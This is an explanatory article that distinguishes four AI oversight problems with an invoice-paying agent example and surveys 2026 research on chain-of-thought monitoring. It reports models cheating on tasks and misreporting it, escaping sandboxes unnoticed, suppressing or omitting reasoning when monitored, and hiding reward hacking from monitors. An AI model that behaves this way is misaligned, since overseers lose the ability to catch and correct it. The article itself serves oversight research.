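# Monitorability, predictability, explainability and controllability as separate AI safety problems

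## What the four problems are

Monitorability, predictability, explainability and controllability are four properties that people may want an advanced AI system to have, and they are studied in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing harm. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor (a person or program that watches the system) can tell whether a given claim about the system's behaviour is true, using the evidence available while the system runs. *Predictability* is how well someone can forecast, before the behaviour occurs, whether such a claim will be true. *Explainability* is how well people can give a true account of what caused the behaviour, in a form they understand. *Controllability* is how well people can get the behaviour they want and prevent, stop or correct the behaviour they do not want.

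The four problems are separate, though people often group them under "oversight" or treat them as parts of one "black box problem". The grouping is understandable because the same tools sometimes help with several of the four. But a tool that a firm buys for one problem may do little for the others, as an ordinary office task shows.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a firm gives its supplier invoices to an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools. The agent opens each invoice as it arrives, looks it up in the accounting system and pays it through the firm's bank. A finance manager records her approvals in a register, and the agent's one rule is never to pay an unapproved invoice. It handles 2,000 invoices a month.

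The manager can ask four things about the rule.

| Question | Property | When | What she seeks | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the agent break the rule? | Predictability | Before | A forecast | The forecast matches what the agent then does |
| Is it breaking the rule now? | Monitorability | During | A detection | Breaches raise an alarm in time, and proper payments seldom do |
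| Why did it break the rule? | Explainability | After | A cause | The stated cause is the real one, and she can understand it |
| Could we have stopped it? | Controllability | Throughout | An effect | The firm can block, halt or correct the payment when it chooses to |

Controllability is the only one of the four properties for which success concerns the payments themselves, rather than what people know about them. The firm can therefore lose money even when one of the other properties is achieved. If the manager forecasts two unapproved payments in March and the agent makes two, the forecast was good, but the firm has still lost money. Similarly, an alarm that goes off at every breach is excellent monitoring, even if the agent behaves badly.

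The times in the table are approximate. The manager may want a reason before a payment leaves, and an auditor may look for breaches in last year's files. The firm can exercise control at any stage, by limiting the agent's permissions in advance, blocking a payment midway, or recovering the money and changing the agent's instructions afterwards. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, divides oversight in much the same way as the table, into auditing before deployment, monitoring during use and investigating afterwards. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) separates anticipating a failure from explaining it later.

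### What the agent consists of

The agent's core is a *language model*, a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is to follow. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until its outputs fit the examples and ratings that its developers supply. Programmers do not write the rules for picking fragments. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda for machine learning (ML), contrasts this with ordinary software, where people write explicit instructions and can often trace an error to its source. The model inside the payment agent receives the rule "if unapproved, do not pay" as a sentence in its instructions, not as a line of code, and the firm has to find out whether the model follows it.

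While processing an invoice, the model uses its fixed weights to compute further numbers, called *activations*, which differ with each input. People who want to see inside the model as it works examine the activations, but these are long lists of unlabeled numbers.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text is called the *chain of thought*. For an invoice, the model might name the supplier, note that the register shows an approval, and conclude that payment is due. But the text may leave out what actually led the model to pay. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reports what produced the behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that chains of thought are not always faithful.

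A language model alone only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add software that passes its requests to tools (here the mailbox, the accounting system and the bank connection), returns the results to the model as new text, and repeats this until the task is finished. A monitor can therefore look in several places, of which UK AISI lists four: activations, the chain of thought, the actions a system takes in the outside world, and the messages that AI systems send one another. The messages would matter to the firm if, for example, it had a second agent check approvals.

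### Why each property is a relation

The question "Is the payment agent monitorable?" can't be answered without more detail. A full claim states that system *S* is monitorable for property *P*, by observer *O*, from evidence *E*, within time *T*, at reliability *R*. Claims about predictability, explainability and controllability need the same details. For controllability, the observer must also be able to act, and the evidence is useful only with a means of acting on it. Changing any one of these details can change the answer from yes to no.

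The difficulty of monitoring depends partly on the property being checked. "No unapproved payment" is easy to check, because the monitor only has to look up each payment in the register. "No payment that the firm will regret" is much harder, because the monitor would need information on whether the goods arrived and whether the price was fair. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a digital assistant that knows how to use a credit card to book flights but chooses the wrong destination. A monitor that checked only for misuse of the card would not flag that booking.

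Forecasts depend just as much on the wording of the property. Suppose each of the 2,000 payments independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the rule. The manager should then expect two breaches a month, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. She can predict with some confidence that March will contain a breach. But if she knows nothing more about a particular payment, her best forecast is that it will almost certainly not break the rule, and she will make that same forecast for the payments that do.

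She lacks evidence that distinguishes one invoice from another. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. It uses the example of six imaginary self-driving systems that have the same expected performance, 62.5 per cent, but fail in different situations. The first car's performance can be largely predicted from how winding the road is, and the second's from how foggy the day is. Two of the others require both facts, and the remaining two show no simple pattern even with both. A passenger who knows the road but not the weather can therefore foresee the first car's failures but not the second's, although the two cars perform equally well on average. Similarly, if the payment agent errs mainly on invoices in foreign currencies, a manager who sorts invoices by currency can forecast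 its breaches far better than one who only counts them.

What can be monitored depends on the observer, because observers have access to different information. The finance manager sees both the payments and the register. The bank sees the payments but not the approvals, so it could not detect a breach of this rule. A firm that rents its model from a developer over the internet can usually see the agent's actions and some of its text, while the developer can also read the activations. Whether an explanation is useful also depends on who receives it. An account of the breach in terms of activations might satisfy an engineer but not help the manager understand what happened.

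Monitorability depends on how soon a breach must be found. Suppose the register updates only overnight. A program that compares the previous day's payments with the register each morning will find every breach, so the agent is monitorable by then, but too late to stop the payments. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to building structured arguments that an AI system is acceptably safe, separates runtime filtering, which blocks an action before the system carries it out, from "catch-and-contain", which lets actions go ahead and shuts the system down once a bad one is found. Catch-and-contain would be enough if the bank let the firm recall a transfer the next day. If not, it only limits the damage to whatever the agent paid before the check.

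The purpose also determines how reliable a monitor must be. Imagine a faster monitor that catches 95 per cent of breaches as they happen and wrongly flags 1 per cent of proper payments. In an average month with two breaches, it catches nearly all of them and raises about 20 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is real. This is a good monitor if each alarm leads an accountant to spend five minutes checking an invoice. But if an alarm blocks the payment and nobody looks at it again, about 20 suppliers a month go unpaid. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for both a high detection rate and few false alarms for a similar reason, which is that operators who hear too many false alarms start to ignore them. The monitor would also miss about one breach a year, which a small firm could probably tolerate but a firm for which a single unapproved payment is a crime could not.

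Finally, the claim leaves open what *S* includes. *AI Safety* (2026), which proposes an architecture for assuring AI systems, calls this boundary relative, since people may be vouching for just the model or for a whole agent, including the software and guardrails around the model. Suppose the firm adds a lock to the bank connection that blocks any transfer without a matching approval. The agent with the lock now keeps the rule, but the model inside it may attempt unapproved payments as often as before. A statement that "the system" is under control would then be true of the agent but not of the model.

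### How earlier schemes joined the problems

Researchers have not always grouped the four problems together, and their groupings have differed. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave control its own heading, alongside verification (proving that a system has certain formal properties), validity (ensuring that a system that meets its requirements does not behave in unwanted ways) and security. It described control with the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Predictability, monitorability and explainability had no separate headings.

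In 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, writing for the AI company DeepMind, divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes specification as the match between the goal designers intend and the behaviour they get, and robustness as safe behaviour under disturbance. It summarises assurance as understanding an AI system and maintaining control of it. Its two examples of assurance are whether people can interpret the rules by which an agent acts, which is a matter of explainability, and whether they can easily and safely turn the agent off, which is a matter of controllability. DeepMind's scheme also included monitoring as a part of assurance, covering both inspecting systems and predicting what they will do.

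Assurance is a broad heading, and its definition varies between sources. *AI safety* (2020), a quantitative survey of the field, defines it as monitoring, understanding and controlling a system during operation, which leaves out prediction. A brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides AI safety into the same three categories but defines assurance as human operators being able to easily analyse and understand the system, which leaves out control as well. If a vendor tells the firm that its payment agent has good "assurance", the manager cannot tell whether somebody can switch the agent off or only understand how it works.

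*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) divided the problems differently, into robustness, monitoring, alignment (building models that represent and safely pursue human values) and systemic safety (the wider setting in which people use models). Its monitoring category is broad, covering detection, explanation, forecasting and an aid to control. It includes anomaly detectors that warn operators, possible explanations of how an anomaly arose, searches for hidden capabilities, and the extrapolation of capabilities that future models may have. It also includes calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, which helps people judge when to override the model.

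There is a case for grouping these problems together, because Hendrycks and colleagues have the human operator in mind. The staff of a nuclear plant, one of their comparisons, want the warning, its likely cause and a sense of when to step in, all in one place. The grouping is less useful for measuring progress, because a laboratory could report large gains in "monitoring" from better anomaly detectors without learning anything about forecasting or causes.

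The habit persists, although it is weakening. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still defines control as monitoring a system and intervening where needed, which makes detection part of control. However, the companion report on AI agents lists auditability, runtime assurance, interruptibility and legibility as separate principles.

### What a swapped remedy costs

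Loose headings do harm when they lead someone with one of these problems to accept a solution to another.

Suppose that the manager worries about unapproved payments, and the vendor offers an agent that gives a reason for each payment it makes. She asks about one payment, and the agent replies that the head of purchasing approved it on Tuesday. The explanation is clear and plausible, but there was no such approval. Hendrycks and colleagues observed in 2021 that language models produced explanations that were fluent and grammatical but entirely fabricated. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, still cautioned that methods for explaining AI outputs can mislead or oversimplify, even though they can also help people monitor decisions. The manager needed to detect the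 unapproved payment, and she could have done so by checking the register, without an explanation from the agent.

Or the firm wants control and gets a person who clicks "approve", so every payment has a named approver but the firm can still stop very few of the wrong ones. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, a human reviewer has effective control only if she has usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both the authority and the ability to change what happens. Otherwise her approval is mostly a formality. Reviewing 2,000 payments a month for half a minute each takes nearly 17 hours, and half a minute may be too short to open the contract behind an invoice. More time would not help much if the reviewer sees only a summary that the agent wrote.

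A firm can also mistake a forecast for control. Tests before launch might show that the agent breaks the rule once in a thousand payments, and the firm might treat that low rate as a safeguard. But knowing the average rate doesn't prevent any breaches, so the agent would still break the rule twice a month. The forecast helps if it identifies which invoices are risky, because the firm can then keep those away from the agent.

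The lock on the bank connection shows the opposite mistake, which is to treat a control measure as an explanation. The lock enforces the rule, and that may be all the firm needs if the rule is its only concern. But the manager still doesn't know why the agent kept trying to pay. It may be misreading the register or following instructions that fraudsters hide in their invoices. If a year of clean accounts persuades the firm to let the same agent order stock through a connection with no lock, the same unknown cause could lead to bad orders.

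## Monitorability: telling what a system is doing

A lock on a bank connection works because a program can look up exactly what is approved. There is no such test for much of what people want to rule out in an AI agent, such as favouring one supplier or skimping on a check, so someone has to watch the agent and judge from the evidence. How well this works depends on both the monitor and the agent, because some agents leave much clearer evidence than others.

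The present debate goes back to July 2025, when Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, UK AISI and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The paper argued that models which reason in human language give overseers an unusual opportunity to look for an intent to misbehave in their reasoning. It warned that this method, like all known methods, misses some misbehaviour, and that it may be fragile, so developers should consider how their decisions affect it. Researchers have since tried to measure how much the reasoning text reveals and how fast that is changing.

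### What counts as monitorable

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can "predict" a chosen property of what an agent does. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same definition. "Predict" here means something close to "infer", because the monitor usually has some record of the agent's work when it makes its judgment, whereas a forecaster has to predict before the work begins.

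AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published in December, defines monitorability more broadly, as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Guan's definition requires someone to name a property first, whereas AISI's leaves "as intended" open. This suits an overseer who does not yet know what might go wrong, but nobody can compute a score from the definition until they specify what is intended. The primer lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as examples of what monitoring should detect.

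*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report that AISI released on the same day, gives a third definition, in which an agent is monitorable to the extent that overseers can catch its misbehaviour. Read literally, this counts only misses and ignores false alarms, so a monitor that flagged all 2,000 of the firm's invoices would score perfectly, though it would be terrible by Guan's standard. A laboratory that fears one disastrous act may reasonably care more about misses than about false alarms.

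There is also a difference between measuring the monitor and measuring the agent. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wants the performance of monitoring setups to inform how much monitoring a powerful agent needs, and keeps the word "monitorability" for whatever makes the agent itself easier or harder to monitor. The distinction matters for any claim about trends. If detection improves from one year to the next, the agents may have become more transparent, or someone may have bought a better monitor. (Engineers who work on runtime verification use the word more narrowly again, for properties that a finite stretch of observed behaviour could settle.)

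Whichever definition one prefers, a lot depends on what the monitor has to find out. Bürger and colleagues, again following Guan, separate three targets:

- The *outcome* is a feature of what the agent produces, such as whether it paid an unapproved invoice.
- The *process* is the steps it took, such as whether it worked out the tax before it approved the total.
- The *influence* is what moved the decision, such as whether the word "urgent" on an invoice led the agent to pay early.

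Without any reasoning text, a monitor can establish the outcome from the approvals register and some of the process from a log of the agent's tool calls. No outside record shows what influenced a particular payment, so for that the monitor depends on the reasoning text or the activations. This gap matters because the reason for some behaviour is the only alarming thing about it. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a model that deliberately fails a test for dangerous skills. Its wrong answers do no harm in themselves.

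Monitoring for influence overlaps with explainability, since both concern causes. But a monitor only has to detect whether one factor, specified in advance, influenced the decision, not explain the decision in full.

### Where a monitor can look

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing, monitoring and investigating. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. Auditors, monitors and investigators use the same kinds of evidence, but a monitor meant to prevent harm has to read it while somebody can still intervene.

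The agent's external actions are the easiest to monitor, because the software around the model has to carry them out and can log them. Taylor's 2026 summary of *Loss of Oversight* describes action-only monitoring as a floor. It works when a harmful action is plainly incriminating, such as a transfer to an account that belongs to no supplier, but much less well when the action looks like ordinary work, such as reviewing a contract slightly less carefully than the agent could.

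The chain of thought can fill some of that gap, and the same summary rates it as the most informative signal monitors currently have. It has helped to expose *reward hacking*, where a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend, and cases where a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. The experts also considered reasoning text some of the most compelling evidence for convincing decision-makers that they need to act. However, the text may be unfaithful, and a monitor has no direct way to see what the model left out.

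Activations are harder to read, but the model cannot work without them. The simplest tool for reading them is a *linear probe*. Researchers collect activations from cases they have labelled, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fit a weight to each activation. When the model runs on a new case, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and flags the case if the sum passes a threshold. This takes very little extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations. But a probe detects only the distinction its examples were labelled for, and it may fail on cases unlike them. According to Taylor's summary, companies have begun to use simple probes in some products, while more advanced methods for reading activations are too immature for most safety-critical work.

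When a task involves more than one agent, the messages between them also matter. If the firm has a second agent check approvals, a monitor that reads only the payment agent's record will find "approval confirmed" but not how the checking agent reached that conclusion. Current systems mostly send messages and store memories as text, so the same monitor can read both. *Loss of Oversight* warns that future systems might store memories as lists of numbers, or keep updating their weights between sessions, and either change would remove text that overseers can now read directly.

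A developer can combine several of these. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring as a series of layers, starting with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people who respond.

### A score for hidden influence

A monitor's verdict on an outcome is fairly easy to check, because someone can look at the register. Checking a verdict on influence requires an experiment, and Bürger and colleagues provide one.

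Suppose the payment agent decides whether to pay each invoice at once or leave it for the month-end run. The firm runs it many times on invoices marked "urgent", then many times on the same invoices with only that word removed. With the word, the agent pays at once in 60 per cent of runs, so *p*₁₁ = 0.60. Without it, the figure is 45 per cent, so *p*₀₁ = 0.45. (The first subscript records whether the word is present, and the second that the agent writes out its reasoning.) The score begins with

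*R* = max(0, *p*₁₁ − *p*₀₁) / *p*₁₁ = (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.60 = 0.25.

The agent pays at once in 60 of every 100 runs with the word. It would have done so in about 45 even without the word, so the word must have made the difference in at least 15, a quarter of the 60. The number could be higher, because the word may also have played a part in some of the other 45.

Next comes the *articulation rate*, the share of those 60 runs in which the reasoning text uses the word as a reason. Another language model reads each text and judges this. It is not enough for the agent to repeat the word while copying out the invoice. If the articulation rate is 2 per cent, then

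*M* = min(1, articulation rate / *R*) = 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08.

A monitorable agent would have cited the word in at least 25 per cent of these runs, but this one cited it in 2 per cent.

In the real experiments, the researchers sampled up to 2,000 reasoning texts for each case and condition. They kept only cases where the two rates differed by more than 8 percentage points, because a smaller difference could be noise or a close decision that happened to go one way. Their hand labels for some of the texts matched the judging model's at least 93 per cent of the time.

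The score describes a batch of runs, so the firm could learn that the word "urgent" often sways the agent without learning whether it affected Tuesday's payment. The score also doesn't penalize false claims of influence. If a model's output listed every detail on the invoice as decisive, the model would get a perfect *M*, but the monitor couldn't tell which details had actually affected the decision.

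### Does needing the reasoning make it readable?

By 2025 several experiments had found models that followed a hint or a bias without mentioning it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued that these models could reach their answers without writing anything, so the text only justified a conclusion already reached internally and could leave out the real reason. When a task is too hard to do without writing, they argued, the model has to write out its reasoning, where a monitor can read it. If they are right, this is reassuring for safety, because the most dangerous projects are presumably also hard. Bürger and colleagues set out to test this explanation.

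Bürger and colleagues think "necessary" covers too many different cases. They replace the yes-or-no question with levels, each stricter than the one before. In the table, a *forward pass* is one run of the network, which produces one fragment of text.

| Level | What has to be true | The payment agent and the word "urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model may be able to answer without reasoning text | The agent would pay at once anyway, and the text may only justify it |
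| 1 | The model needs the text to reach its answer | The agent has to convert a foreign currency in writing, but "urgent" can affect the decision separately |
| 2 | The model needs the text to process the monitored property | "Urgent" has its effect by biasing the written steps, and has little effect apart from them |
| 3.*m* | Processing the property takes at least *m* forward passes in a row, mainly devoted to it | The agent has to work through the urgency at length before it can decide |

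In the main test, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to diagnose patients with one of ten thyroid conditions from medical records listing 22 attributes, such as age, medication and laboratory values. The researchers counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the right answer without it. Even in those cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers, and a field called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24 per cent. The model almost never mentioned either in its reasoning, and *M* was close to zero for both. Sex and age also went largely unmentioned in a second set of diagnoses with 48 possible conditions.

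These failures could still belong to Level 1 if the attribute affected the answer separately, after the written reasoning was done. To check, the researchers took reasoning the model had written without seeing the attribute, found the point at which its answer had settled, and inserted the attribute there while holding the reasoning fixed. If the attribute worked separately, inserting it there should have produced its full effect. The insertion produced about 7 per cent of that effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore ran through the reasoning, even though the reasoning hardly mentioned the attribute. That puts the failures at Level 2 or above.

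Emmons and colleagues had found almost perfect monitorability on tasks where models needed their reasoning, and the new results do not overturn that finding. Bürger and colleagues think it very likely that those experiments were at Level 3.*m*, where they hypothesise that reasoning becomes monitorable once *m* is large enough. If so, a monitor is likely to catch an agent that must plan a fraud over many steps, but unlikely to catch one with a slight bias towards certain suppliers. No one has yet confirmed this for dangerous behaviour. The new study used harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading systems.

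A mathematical argument reaches a similar conclusion for outcomes. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, call the prompt *X*, the reasoning text *Z*, the output *O* and the monitored property of the output *Y*. They ask how much more accurate an ideal monitor becomes if it reads the reasoning as well as the prompt. The gain, δ, satisfies

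0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)),

where *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is the *mutual information*, the amount that the reasoning reveals about the property beyond what the prompt already reveals. If it is zero, reading the text is useless for that property. They then split up what the text reveals about the whole output:

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*).

When a model needs its reasoning, the left-hand side is above zero. But all of that information may be in the last term, which covers other features of the output. Suppose the agent's text converts an invoice from yen to pounds. A monitor could learn exactly how much the agent would pay, but nothing about whether it would wait for approval. So the reasoning must be informative about the output to help monitoring, but that alone isn't enough.

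An ideal monitor never does worse when given more to read, but real monitors can. Anwar and colleagues trace real monitors' errors to two sources. A monitor may fail to infer from the agent's reasoning what the agent will do, or it may predict the action correctly but misjudge whether it counts as a breach. They expect misjudgements to be the larger problem with current models, partly because plausible rationalisations can distract a monitor.

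### Control over the reasoning text

Up to this point the missing influences were omissions that nobody had asked for. A separate worry is that a model might shape its reasoning text deliberately. Researchers study this through *CoT controllability*, the model's ability to alter its reasoning on request. They ask it to solve a problem while, for example, avoiding a certain word in its reasoning, and count how often it complies. High scores are bad news for monitors. (A model with high CoT controllability is not more controllable by people in the ordinary sense.)

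The early results were good. OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, ranging from DeepSeek R1 to GPT-5.2, on CoT-Control, a benchmark of more than 13,000 tasks, according to Shivam in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. Scores ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 per cent. The models' reasoning often included a note that they were breaking the instruction, but they continued to break it.

Later results weakened that reassurance. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (text fragments), GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9 per cent. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports these figures from the *system card*, or safety report, that OpenAI published with Astra in September 2026. Because the figures cover a narrow range of lengths, they should not be compared directly with the earlier 15.4 per cent, but they can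 be compared with one another. Length probably matters. AISI also found that recent models had become better at leaving out specified content but still struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words.

The tests measure what a model can hide when told to, so even a score of 60.9 per cent doesn't show that it hides anything in normal use. AISI states the same limit on its own finding and gives no figure for how often such omissions occur in practice. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, OpenAI's researchers found that models with more control over their reasoning were in some tests no better at getting past monitors.

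The score also combines abilities that may be largely unrelated. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) separates *suppression* (leaving something out) from *addition* (such as numbering each sentence) and *style* (such as writing in Spanish). Across twelve models, performance on the addition and style tasks tended to rise together, with an average correlation of 0.61, while their correlation with suppression averaged −0.29. Models that were good at addition and style also tended to be easier to monitor, while models that were good at suppression were often harder to monitor. The sample is small, and correlations do not establish causes. Still, a developer could report a rising overall score because its new model is better at writing in capital letters, which is harmless. Van Deventer and colleagues recommend reporting suppression separately.

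A low score can also mislead. Qwen3-8B left out the effect of a patient's sex even though nobody had asked it to conceal that effect.

### What the 2026 measurements show

AISI has tracked several features that monitoring relies on in its pre-release tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* concludes that many of them are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press account of the report, gives detailed figures.

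One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best model AISI had tested earlier solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. This matters for the argument from necessity, because each rise in what a model can do without written reasoning moves more tasks down to Level 0, where even Emmons and colleagues would not expect its reasoning text to be reliable.

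In another test, models attempted to get out of a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it made. For earlier models the figure was below 15 per cent. The 45 per cent needs some care:

- It leaves out the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused. Counting those, the model got out unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs.
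- AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.
- A run counts only if the model both gets out and raises no alarm, so the figure would rise if models simply became better at getting out, even with detection unchanged.
- The newest model in the test, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, scored 32 per cent. That is worse than the early models but better than Mythos 5.2.

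The monitor also caught nearly all the cases where getting out required the most complex actions, which fits the idea that long, elaborate misbehaviour is easier to see. The evidence shows an increase in risk in this setting, but not how much of the increase comes from weaker monitorability.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies the causes of these changes using two proxies for monitorability: what a model can do without reasoning text and how far it can control that text. Models can solve more without writing out their reasoning when initial training makes them better at predicting text, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for good outputs, can increase its control over the text, as can training on data that other models wrote. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect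 but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Developers use initial training to improve text prediction, so part of the loss of monitorability seems to come with that progress.

OpenAI had already acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable. The model's system card reports that it sometimes wrote much less reasoning when it knew that someone was monitoring it, and that a few successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning text at all. The card also reports that Astra triggered about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well have behaved better, but the drop in flags is weaker evidence of this when a model is harder to monitor, because the monitors may be catching a smaller share of what happens. The card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra,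 reports a further decline in monitorability in some tests, according to the blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by thezvi.

In one AISI result, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records of simulations in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning text. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) notes that OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the drop in detection, so the size of the effect is uncertain. More evidence would not make an ideal monitor worse, but this one may have accepted a plausible excuse in the reasoning for an action it would otherwise have questioned. Other experiments have found that reasoning text helps monitors catch problems that the actions alone do not reveal, so a developer has to test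 its own combination of agent and monitor.

AISI's test of cheating shows how models behave in ordinary work rather than in staged attacks. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went beyond what a task allowed or broke a stated rule to reach the goal. It ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that stronger models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, which AISI takes as a sign that training matters more than capability. When asked afterwards, the models both admitted to the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Some wrote hardly any reasoning about the step, while others considered whether it was cheating and took it anyway.

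AISI searched for the cheating through manual review and with a language model as a monitor. It refined the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used examples that people had identified by hand to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. The monitor may still have missed some cases, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. The practical lesson for overseers is to check the record of a model's actions before relying on what the model writes or admits.

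Monitoring can still work despite these problems. Jordan Taylor, the lead author of both AISI reports, said in May that, in his personal view, people can usually catch AI systems when they deliberately do bad things, but that cases in which the model itself is unaware of the problem are much harder. Astra and Mythos 5.2 came later, but AISI still considered monitoring useful in December. However, it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

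### What research can do now

The easiest step is to score only a model's output during RL and keep its reasoning out of the reward, though this takes some discipline. If RL penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, training can remove the mention and leave the cheating in place. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning during RL, investigated, and concluded that the effects were probably not substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

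Monitoring can still fail when the reasoning text is kept out of the reward. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on three tasks without scoring the reasoning. The rewards favoured the wrong result, such as answers longer than the prompt allowed. The models learned to exceed the limit while their written reasoning was still about how to stay within it, and some answers were three times the permitted length. Averaged over the three tasks, the monitor flagged only 18 per cent of the runs in which a model exploited a faulty reward. Real training rewards are often slightly wrong, so this could happen by accident.

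Yan and Hewitt also tried a remedy in which a language model studied the training runs, guessed what the reward really favoured, and added that guess to the prompt so that the model being trained would discuss it. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 percentage points on one measure and 42 on another. Anwar and colleagues rewarded reasoning that is informative about the output. In their experiments, this preserved monitorability even when they also trained the model against a monitor.

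These methods conflict with the advice to leave reasoning text alone, since Anwar's reward acts on it directly. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges a similar conflict over *process supervision*, which rewards a model for its reasoning steps as well as its answer. Process supervision may improve safety but make the reasoning less useful to monitors, and the brief accepts that future research could favour it anyway. For now, leaving the reasoning alone looks like the better default for large models, because the evidence for training towards monitorability comes from much smaller experiments.

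Another step is to measure every release in the same way. *Loss of Oversight* recommends that developers track and report changes in the features that oversight relies on. Redwood Research has proposed that outside evaluators verify reports on *opaque serial depth*, roughly the longest chain of computation a model can run without putting any of it into readable text. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, to reveal a change of architecture before customers depended on it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) suggests letting independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims, such as that monitors cover all internal uses, would detect a rogue agent, and are themselves trustworthy.

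Measuring monitorability can take a lot of computing. Bürger and colleagues used about 5,000 hours on specialised chips to study small models on four datasets, and the same method would take far more on a leading model. Outside evaluators also need access to a model's reasoning, which developers may restrict. According to Exame, OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process full reasoning text only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI said that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Models from one family may miss the same problems, so a monitor from the same developer as the model it checks is a weaker check.

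Developers could also choose models that are easier to monitor. Инк reports that earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model with short reasoning, and is easier to monitor. But the smaller model needs more computing power to do this, which becomes a significant expense at millions of requests a day, and customers may never notice they are paying for it.

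The longer-term option is to develop monitors that read activations, which would still work if the text became useless. OpenAI already uses probes as its first layer and is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to relying on visible reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* describes such methods as a promising fallback, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

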